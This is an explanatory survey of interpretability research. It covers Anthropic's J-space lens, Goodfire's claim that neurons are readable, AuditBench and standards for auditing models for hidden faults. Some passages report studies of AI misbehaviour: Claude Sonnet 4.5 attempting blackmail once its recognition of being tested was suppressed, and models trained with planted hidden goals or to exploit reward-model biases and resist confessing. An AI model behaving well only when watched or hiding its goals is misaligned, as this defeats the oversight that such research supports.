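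When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently. Even with the J-space suppressed over the widest band of layers, it classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage almost as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that required an unspoken intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, and its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

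Claude also did much better on school maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this to the written steps replacing some of what the J-space would otherwise have held. A lens for unwritten steps therefore becomes more valuable as newer models do more reasoning without writing it down.

In this experiment, the researchers removed only the ten strongest directions at each token and left some layers alone, so some of the abilities that survived may have relied on what remained of the J-space. Anthropic's shorter account overstates the removal by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely.

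### Facts the model uses without words

Swapping single concepts gives more precise evidence of what bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read the question. Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it.

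Claude also used information that did not appear in the readings. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right places, which requires some record of how many characters each line contains, but the readings showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and Claude answered 46. Replacing every count in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

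Claude tracked the length of a line, a simple state of the text, well enough to act on it. Someone relying on the lens would have concluded that this part of its world model was missing. A network could also track a game board or a patient's condition without any of it appearing as words, especially if it had practiced the task a lot in training.

Researchers can look for such a fact by asking the model a question, which can bring the fact into the J-space. But they have to know what to ask, and the question changes the computation they are studying. The readings also show which states a model is working with, but not the rules that connect them. Nanda's commentary similarly distinguishes finding a network's variables from finding the algorithms that compute them. Like an attribution graph, each reading covers only what one prompt activates.

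### How far to trust the words

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- The lens has directions only for single tokens. It represents "blackmail" as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words.
- It returns an unordered collection. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them, although other work has found that networks do represent who did what to whom.
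- At some positions, the researchers could not make sense of the top words. They did not measure how often this happens.
- They do not know whether the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read it.

To address the first limit, they built a direction for each of about 12,700 common words by averaging the model's activations on passages that the word would naturally complete. With these directions, they could identify longer words such as "photosynthesis", and swapping the Tchaikovsky direction for the Beethoven one changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the method sometimes showed the model's final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

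An experiment that didn't use the lens gives some support to the boundary at 38%. The researchers blended the input representations of two country names in varying proportions. In earlier layers, the activation varied smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, it settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed looking for a sharp transition of this kind. The result doesn't rule out readable content in earlier layers.

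The best outside check so far comes from Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, who replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They built their lens from only 25 passages of text. Their replication makes it unlikely that the main result is specific to Claude, but Nanda is less convinced by some of the more detailed claims about the J-space and thinks they may not hold in every model. He expects the lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives, so he would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses.

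It did this well on a chatbot of the kind that NLA-equipped agents investigated, which researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models. It detected the words "reward" and "bias" inside the chatbot at the start of its responses, even when the question was unrelated, such as a multiplication problem. It found neither word in a comparison model without the planted motive, and the logit lens found neither in the chatbot. Nanda was very impressed, but he warns that this kind of training can make a model represent its narrow subject all the time, which would make the planted motive easier to find than a motive in an ordinary model.

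Another experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret an edit. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a staged scenario, and the readings included "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. The researchers conclude that recognising the test had been one cause of its good behaviour. Nanda agrees that there is probably some effect, but says the edit may also have stopped the model from writing words such as "test", which alone could have changed what it did next.

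Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous model. Training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it runs automatically, as Claude's line breaking does, and the lens might then show no sign of it.

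## The 2026 claim that most neurons are already readable

Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens all translate activations into other terms, partly because single neurons had seemed too muddled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons were readable all along. He contends that researchers, himself included, misread the famous examples of neurons that mix unrelated concepts. If he is right, people can study a network's neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

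Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects. He co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which made the best-known mixed neuron famous, and started OpenAI's 2023 project to label neurons automatically. He describes the new essay as informal and a working hypothesis. His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability and stands to gain from the conclusion. In *intentional design*, a Goodfire researcher describes developing technology to steer models during training. The company's valuation reached $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

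### Cats, cars and V shapes

Neuron 4e:55 in Google's image classifier InceptionV1 became the textbook case of a polysemantic neuron because it responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, which have no obvious connection. Cammarata returned to the pictures and asked what single thing they might have in common. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both come to a point, and he concluded that the neuron detects V shapes.

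This description covers cases that "cats and cars" does not. The neuron also responds to a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), and to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, according to IBTimes UK. Round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

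The mistake resembles the one with Othello-GPT, whose representation of the board looked complicated until researchers stopped labelling the discs black and white. But people can often find something that a set of pictures has in common after seeing them, so predicting the neuron's response to new pictures would be a better test. Cammarata also revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The V shape may therefore explain why the neuron responds to both without fully explaining when it fires.

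Cammarata also withdraws an early example of overlapping features, or superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron reads this combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

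His best evidence comes from retraining the network. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. If superposition were the cause, neurons in the smaller networks should instead have responded to more unrelated things. In the last layer of the original network, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After he improved the architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret.

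This tests superposition more directly than reinterpreting one neuron does, because it varies the amount of room for concepts, which is what matters according to the theory. But the test used an image classifier, which may need far fewer concepts than a language model.

### How one neuron comes to cover several things

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it repeatedly extends what it already detects to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a reasonable extension of the one before, though someone who saw only the trained network might think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

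Another neuron seemed to respond to a mix of text containing "pr", web addresses full of encoded characters, and Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them too.

For Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he counts neuron poles instead of whole neurons. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Neurons in many recent models have two active ends because their activation is a product,

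activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where x is the input to the multi-layer perceptron, and g and u are lists of learned weights. The first factor acts as a gate. If g · x = 3, the gate is about 2.86, so u · x = 2 gives an activation of 5.7 and u · x = −2 gives −5.7. If g · x = −3, the gate is nearly closed at −0.14, and the activation is only about 0.3 in size either way. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, so its two poles push the stream in opposite directions.

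The results depend on whether poles or neurons are counted. A neuron that responds to one subject at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole counts as two successes. If 90% of poles respond to a single subject and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons would respond to a single subject at each pole, and many of those would still respond to two different subjects.

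### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's headline numbers come from three different measurements.

| Model | What was examined | Criterion | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | A short description predicts the neuron's activations well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 randomly chosen neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | One main job | About 90% |

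In the 2023 project *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of text on which a neuron fired and had it write a short description. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and was scored on how well its predictions matched. The 1.7% is the share of neurons that passed by the project's most generous measure. A neuron could fail because it had no single meaning, but also because GPT-4 described it badly or predicted its activations poorly.

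For the new audits, Cammarata used much better AI tools and asked a looser question, whether a neuron had one main meaning. Both GPT-2 XL results are for the same network, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from the change in tools and criteria. Chance explains little of it, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points. Scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 method could separate the effect of the tools from that of the criteria.

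The further rise to 90% might partly reflect a real difference between the models, because Cammarata expects larger networks to have more specific neurons. But the rise also involves the switch from neurons to poles. He estimates that about another 7% of poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2% to 4%.

### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The objection applies especially to recursive generalization. If a neuron that generalizes from "iy" to "do it yourself" still counts as having one job, a sufficiently inventive labeller could connect almost anything. One test would be to mix texts from two unrelated neurons and measure how often the same AI tools report a single job.

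Weak activations make it harder to say whether a neuron has one job. Cammarata's examples include a neuron for Donald Trump that also fires weakly for MAGA hats and people related to him, and one for the Titanic that fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. The number of neurons with one job therefore depends on how weak an activation the labeller counts. The tools can also make a neuron look mixed when it isn't. Some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text.

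Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such thresholds and says he included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. He cares more about why different things activate the same neuron. In the sets he examined most closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted, though the samples were small. This is a weaker claim than saying 97% of neurons have one meaning, and it is the one relevant to superposition.

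### The technical paper

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the audit. Cammarata is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check.

The researchers grouped each neuron's activity by how earlier neurons drive it and later ones use it, rather than by whether the texts that activate it look alike. Most neurons had a single group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they represent more than one thing.

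Tigges and colleagues tested how much weak activity matters by removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. This raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, for example, the typical probability of the correct token would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%. So most of the activity that is hardest to label has little effect on average. But large effects on rare inputs can occur even when the average increase in loss is small, as happened when researchers removed the circuit that distinguished two board games.

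The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions and tested them in three ways:

- A second model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron, measured against the most that such a replacement could recover.
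- A model wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. A rough label such as "Colorado" would distinguish the right passages from random ones, but might fail on passages about neighbouring states. The second test is closer to what a safety researcher would need, because it checks whether the description can stand in for the neuron. On that test, over a quarter of the recoverable effect is still missing.

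*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), points out that all such results depend on the texts used. It proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. These tests would show whether the labels stay accurate on unfamiliar material, where people most want warnings from interpretability. The post also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does, a test that natural language autoencoders have failed.

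### Evidence from other groups

By late November, no independent group appeared to have repeated Goodfire's audit, but other researchers had reached related conclusions by different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons in multi-layer perceptrons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and used the neurons directly to trace circuits. This supports studying neurons, but a short list of active neurons may still be hard to understand.

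*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written through Anthropic's fellowship programme, comes closest to testing the mixing itself. It examines both the texts that make each neuron fire and, using the Jacobian lens, what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B contributes "John" both when it fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it fires for John the apostle, the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by when it fires, the neuron looks badly mixed, and an existing automated description made on that basis didn't mention the name.

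Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view but doesn't confirm his 90% figure. A neuron that did one thing in one text and something unrelated in another could still pass their test. The Jacobian lens can also miss concepts that have no single-token name.

Superposition would remain even if every neuron had one clear meaning. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives examples of mixed neurons without superposition, and superposition without mixed neurons is also possible. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, so their contributions have to overlap there. Cammarata's evidence challenges superposition as an explanation of why neurons look mixed, but researchers who read the residual stream may still have to separate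 overlapping signals.

### From labelled neurons to an understood network

Some early reactions were ecstatic. One OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were generally calmer. Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture, and Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, reportedly thought it was merely fine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded with a sceptical parable. In *AI #191* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the first reactions "got out of hand", but he still thought the findings made the problem look substantially easier.

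Much of this disagreement is about how useful neuron labels are. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Neither label would reveal the plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger combinations, and Nanda thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture.

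Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His estimate needn't contradict the 90% figure. A person could know nearly every word in a language and still be unable to follow an argument written in it. Similarly, neuron labels might identify the things a world model tracks without giving the rules for how those things change.

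Cammarata expects neurons to become easier to understand as more of them are explained, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He therefore thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out one vague concept such as deception. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs. After the essay spread, he said some people had taken his claims too far, and he conceded that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

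*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some early evidence on whether single neurons are useful in practice. When used to detect harmful text in open models, neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had done worse than linear probes. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models, a task for which labelled examples may not be available in advance.

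## By what standards progress should be judged

Labelled neurons were more useful for some tasks than for others, so whether they count as progress depends on the standard. The same problem affects all eight cases, because researchers tested them in such different ways that nobody can rank them by score.

| Case | Size of system | What researchers read | Main test | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
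| Board games | About 25 million weights (Othello) | The owner of each disc; planned routes in Sokoban | Editing the board or plan and checking the moves | Over half the neurons in the best-studied Othello layer |
| Street maps, orbits and video | Mostly small, specialised networks | A taxi's position; orbits and forces; direction of motion | Comparing two routes to one place; detours; new tasks | One map or law that fits everything the network does |
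| AlphaZero and Pleiades | A superhuman chess program; 7 billion weights (Pleiades) | New chess concepts; a signal for Alzheimer's disease | Puzzles for four grandmasters; blood data from 25 new people | A statement of the chess concepts in words |
| Feature dictionaries and traced circuits | Commercial Claude models | Millions of features; the steps behind single answers | Swapping "Texas" for "California" | Attention, error nodes and about three-quarters of prompts |
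| Weight-sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Three small circuits | Keeping only the circuit, then deleting it | At least 85% of sampled weights |
| Natural language autoencoders | Commercial Claude models | A paragraph about one activation | Rebuilding the activation; finding a planted motive | All other layers; what caused the behaviour |
| J-space | Commercial Claude models | Single words the model is reasoning with | Swapping one unspoken concept for another | Skills that run without words |
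| Single neurons | 32 billion weights (Qwen3-32B) | The main job of each neuron | Replacing neurons with predictions from their descriptions (in another Qwen model) | What neurons do in combination |

Researchers could check the board they read from the Othello model against the rules of the game. Nobody has a correct list of Claude's concepts, so researchers have to test readings of Claude less directly. The five standards below cover most of what people want from a reading, but a reading can meet each of them without researchers understanding the network.

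### Readable by a person

Most of the eight cases produced something a person can read, such as a board, a list of words or a circuit with 12 nodes. AlphaZero's chess concepts only partly met this standard, because some grandmasters seemed to learn them from examples but nobody could write them down.

Readable text can easily be wrong. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trained on deliberately false descriptions wrote plausible English and rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one. Neuron labels have a similar weakness, because an inventive labeller can find a common theme in almost any set of texts.

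Some definitions of a good explanation don't mention readability. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses one by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, which requires an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. A paragraph from an NLA doesn't qualify on its own because it doesn't trace the causes.

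### Faithful to the network

Interventions provide the best evidence of faithfulness. Othello-GPT predicted moves for the edited board, Claude answered "Sacramento" after the swap to California, and swapping an unspoken concept in the J-space changed the answer as expected in 70% of cases. The evidence for NLAs is weaker, since the rabbit edit worked only about half the time. In the taxi networks, a probe found the right junction, but the network did not treat each junction as one place, so a single map drawn from the probe would have been unfaithful.

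A successful intervention doesn't require much understanding. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour and found a rate of 0%, because the model recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. The edit showed that the direction affected the behaviour, but not how.

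Pruning can also produce a circuit that passes its test even though the network never used it. In one case, pruning left a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed a meaningless task.

### Leaving nothing relevant out

Only tiny networks have come close to meeting this standard. The Alignment Research Center explained a network with ten weights well enough to derive its error rate, and believes it more or less understands one with 32. The circuit for closing quotation marks is sufficient for that task, but the network that contains it does many other things.

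A complete description of a network is useful only if it is also much shorter than the network, because a printout of all the weights would be trivially complete and would explain nothing.

As the J-space showed, the share of variance a description explains is a poor guide to how much it leaves out. Replacing part of the network with the description and measuring how much performance drops is more informative, although an average over ordinary text can hide failures on rare inputs.

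### Right about unseen inputs

The bracket-counting circuit meets this standard best. Researchers used it to predict two kinds of mistake and then got the network to make both. The Othello edits also worked on boards that no legal game could produce.

Explanations of large models have done worse. Karvonen and colleagues found that descriptions from NLAs didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effect of editing a prompt. Their cases came mostly from real conversations. An automated investigator looked for surprising behaviour, edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour then occurred, using 30 responses each time. Opus judged claims that a given edit would make a large difference. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

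The result held when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings. However, the predictors could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out steering and patching because these come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict, so the study doesn't show whether those methods would help.

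Good predictions can also come from experience of a model's behaviour, without knowledge of its internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits would change behaviour. One version of each model learned from experiments on itself, and another learned from experiments on the other model. The versions trained on the other model predicted its behaviour as well as it predicted its own, so there was no sign that either model drew on special access to its own internal state.

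### More useful than simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders failed this standard when linear probes beat them at detecting harmful requests. The Jacobian lens did better in one test, where it revealed signs of a planted motive that the older logit lens did not. Agents with an NLA also found that motive more often than agents without one.

The broadest comparison so far is less encouraging. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the model from confessing, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

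With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. A helper model wrote many opening passages, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of replying as a chatbot. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any group of models. Tools that read or edit activations helped on one group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

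Part of the problem was the investigator agent, which overlooked accurate evidence from some tools, couldn't separate it from noise or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. A more capable agent might get more out of those tools.

Researchers often defend unreliable tools as sources of hypotheses that people can check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, faulty training data had made Claude answer English prompts in Russian. They report that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. An NLA may still save time by pointing to one possible cause among many, but these four cases don't show that it finds causes nobody would have considered.

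### Stricter tests or useful results

Sharkey and colleagues use a definition of understanding that covers both predicting behaviour and achieving other practical goals. Researchers disagree about which kind of success should guide the field.

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, wants to measure progress by ever stricter tests of explanations. He bases them on two ideas:

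- For a feature, a researcher writes an explanation of when it activates, predicts its activations from that explanation and puts the predictions in place of the real ones. The model should perform as well as before.
- For a circuit, the explanation should pass causal scrubbing or something stricter, again without a loss of performance.

Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Such a test can't show which of two methods is better, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time. The test used on weight-sparse transformers is slightly stricter than the one in the earlier study of indirect objects, because it uses averages over all the training data rather than only over examples of the task. Goodfire's neuron descriptions had partial success on the first kind of test.

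Gao also sees little incentive for researchers to adopt a stricter test, because under one a better explanation may get a score that looks no more impressive than older results. He thinks the field should give more credit for rigour.

The main objection is that higher scores on these tests may never make anyone safer. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders for a given number of active features. The error fell, but the team didn't know how low it had to be or what a lower error would make possible. They learned little in the first six months about whether the method could make any activation readable, and far more when they tried it on practical problems such as detecting harmful requests.

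The team therefore judges methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for an aim on future ones. A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers more confident that they had moved closer to the real aim. In auditing games, for example, researchers try to find a goal planted in a current model, which stands in for finding hidden goals in future systems.

But researchers can overfit a proxy task. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such thoughts and still miss a model that deceived people more carefully. The team also criticises the original hidden-goal experiment because investigators could search a dataset that included the documents used to plant the goal, which let some succeed through little more than a sophisticated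 text search.

A strict test can expose a false explanation even if it is useful, while a proxy task can show that an accurate explanation doesn't help with the problem. The DeepMind team also accepts falsifiable predictions as proxy tasks, so the bracket circuit's predicted mistakes would count as progress by both standards.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

Another weakness of strict tests is that incompatible explanations can pass them equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

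They used networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps give the same answers, including:

XOR = (A or B) and not (A and B)

XOR = (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Looking inside a network may not settle which computation it performs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when its inputs A and B are both 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. Two descriptions fit this neuron exactly. It computes "A or B" if a researcher treats every activation above 0.5 as "true", and "A and B" if the cutoff is 1.5.

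Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits within this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as they would if they implemented the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

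The problem grew with network size. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four did not clearly reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

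These are toy networks, and nobody has shown that the numbers are as bad in language models. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter, since it would be odd to reject an entirely different one because it needs one more node. It seems more promising to require that an explanation also justify what it leaves out, as causal scrubbing does.

Someone who only wants to steer a network can use any explanation that makes the steering work. The choice between explanations matters more when they agree on every input tested but differ on others. In the pruned story models, for instance, the two possible rules for choosing a pronoun agreed on every sentence used for pruning, but not on sentences where both names had the same gender.

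### What the 2027 goal would have to mean

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal is too vague for an outsider to check, and even the deadline could mean the start or the end of the year.

We first need to settle which problems count. Amodei eventually hopes for a kind of brain scan that would find a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, its weaknesses to jailbreaks, and its cognitive strengths and weaknesses. If "most" means more than half of such a list, a method could meet the goal and still miss a tendency to lie. A separate target for each kind of problem would be clearer.

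Defining "reliably" requires a maximum miss rate (the share of real faults that an audit fails to find) and a maximum rate of false alarms. If five models in 100 have a fault, an audit that finds 86% of faults but wrongly flags 10% of sound models would correctly flag about four models and wrongly flag nine or ten. Fewer than a third of its alarms would be real. *AuditBench* doesn't measure false alarms, because it doesn't penalize its investigator for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right.

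The goal also needs a comparison with other methods. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a later target that included one, which was to use interpretability by 1 October 2026 in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The company had moderate confidence in achieving this but didn't say how much signal would be enough. On 19 October it retired the broader goal that contained this target and said that all its recent safety reports included evidence from interpretability. That shows that auditors use the methods, but not how many faults they would have missed without them. Anthropic's current *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) has no dated goal for interpretability.

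Anthropic set a more precise standard for a different goal, finding jailbreaks. It wanted an internal method that did at least as well as everyone in its public bounty programme combined. Across eight questions and three generations of safety filters, the internal method won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Anthropic did the judging itself, but the method could have failed to meet this standard.

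An equally checkable goal for interpretability might require auditors to miss fewer than 5% of hidden deceptive tendencies and raise false alarms on fewer than 5% of sound models. It might also require them to find clearly more faults than auditors with the same funding who can't look inside the model.

The comparison should record which faults each method finds, as well as how many. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability should be one part of a portfolio of safeguards, and a weaker method can still be valuable in a portfolio if it finds faults that others miss. When the *AuditBench* agent could read transcripts from an automated testing program, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, but it identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it used chat alone.

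### What twenty planted faults can show

The natural way to measure a miss rate is to plant faults and see how many auditors find. Suppose they find all 20. If the true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − m)²⁰

Setting this to 0.05 gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

At 95% confidence, finding all 20 planted faults still allows a miss rate of up to about 14%. If the auditors missed one of the 20, the limit would rise to about 22%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, they would have to find 59 out of 59, and for 1% they would need 299 out of 299. Five out of five would be enough to show that a method finds more than half of such faults. A small test can therefore establish the goal's "most" for planted faults, but establishing "reliably" could take many more of them.

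The number of tests can also be misleading when the tests are not independent. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and a tool that finds flattery in one model will probably find it in another. If an auditor succeeded on all 56 models, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 5% if they counted as 56 independent tests, but 19% if they counted as only 14.

These calculations apply only to faults like the planted ones, and the way researchers plant a fault strongly affects how often tools find it. The best *AuditBench* tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker training against confessing. On models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared.

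Faults that arise on their own may be even harder to find than planted ones. An auditor can often find a planted fault by looking for concepts that seem out of place, but in the natural cases that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt.

Suppose 30% of a model's real faults are of kinds that nobody has planted, and the audit might miss all of them. Even after a perfect score on 20 planted faults, the overall miss rate could be as high as

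0.30 + 0.70 × 0.14 ≈ 0.40

Nobody knows the share of such faults, so planting more of the familiar kinds can't remove this uncertainty. Auditors could get some evidence by listing the faults they find before a model's release and later checking how many of the faults users discovered were on the list. This would still miss any fault that neither auditors nor users noticed.

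## How fast reading has advanced beside the growth of capabilities

Researchers who validate an audit on this year's models may have to use it on much stronger ones next year. In a 2025 essay, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Several groups measure how fast capabilities grow, though with large uncertainties. Interpretability has no comparable measure, so researchers can only compare individual results by date.

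### Two measures of capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model on every task six times. It then fits a curve of the form

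P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the function that probes use. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is one half. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.7, a 15-minute task gives σ(0.7 × 2), or about 0.80. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes.

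METR estimated a task-completion time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The estimate therefore doubled at least four times in under 14 months. But METR's running record of these estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, labels anything above 16 hours as unreliable because the test set contained too few tasks that hard. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) points out that METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

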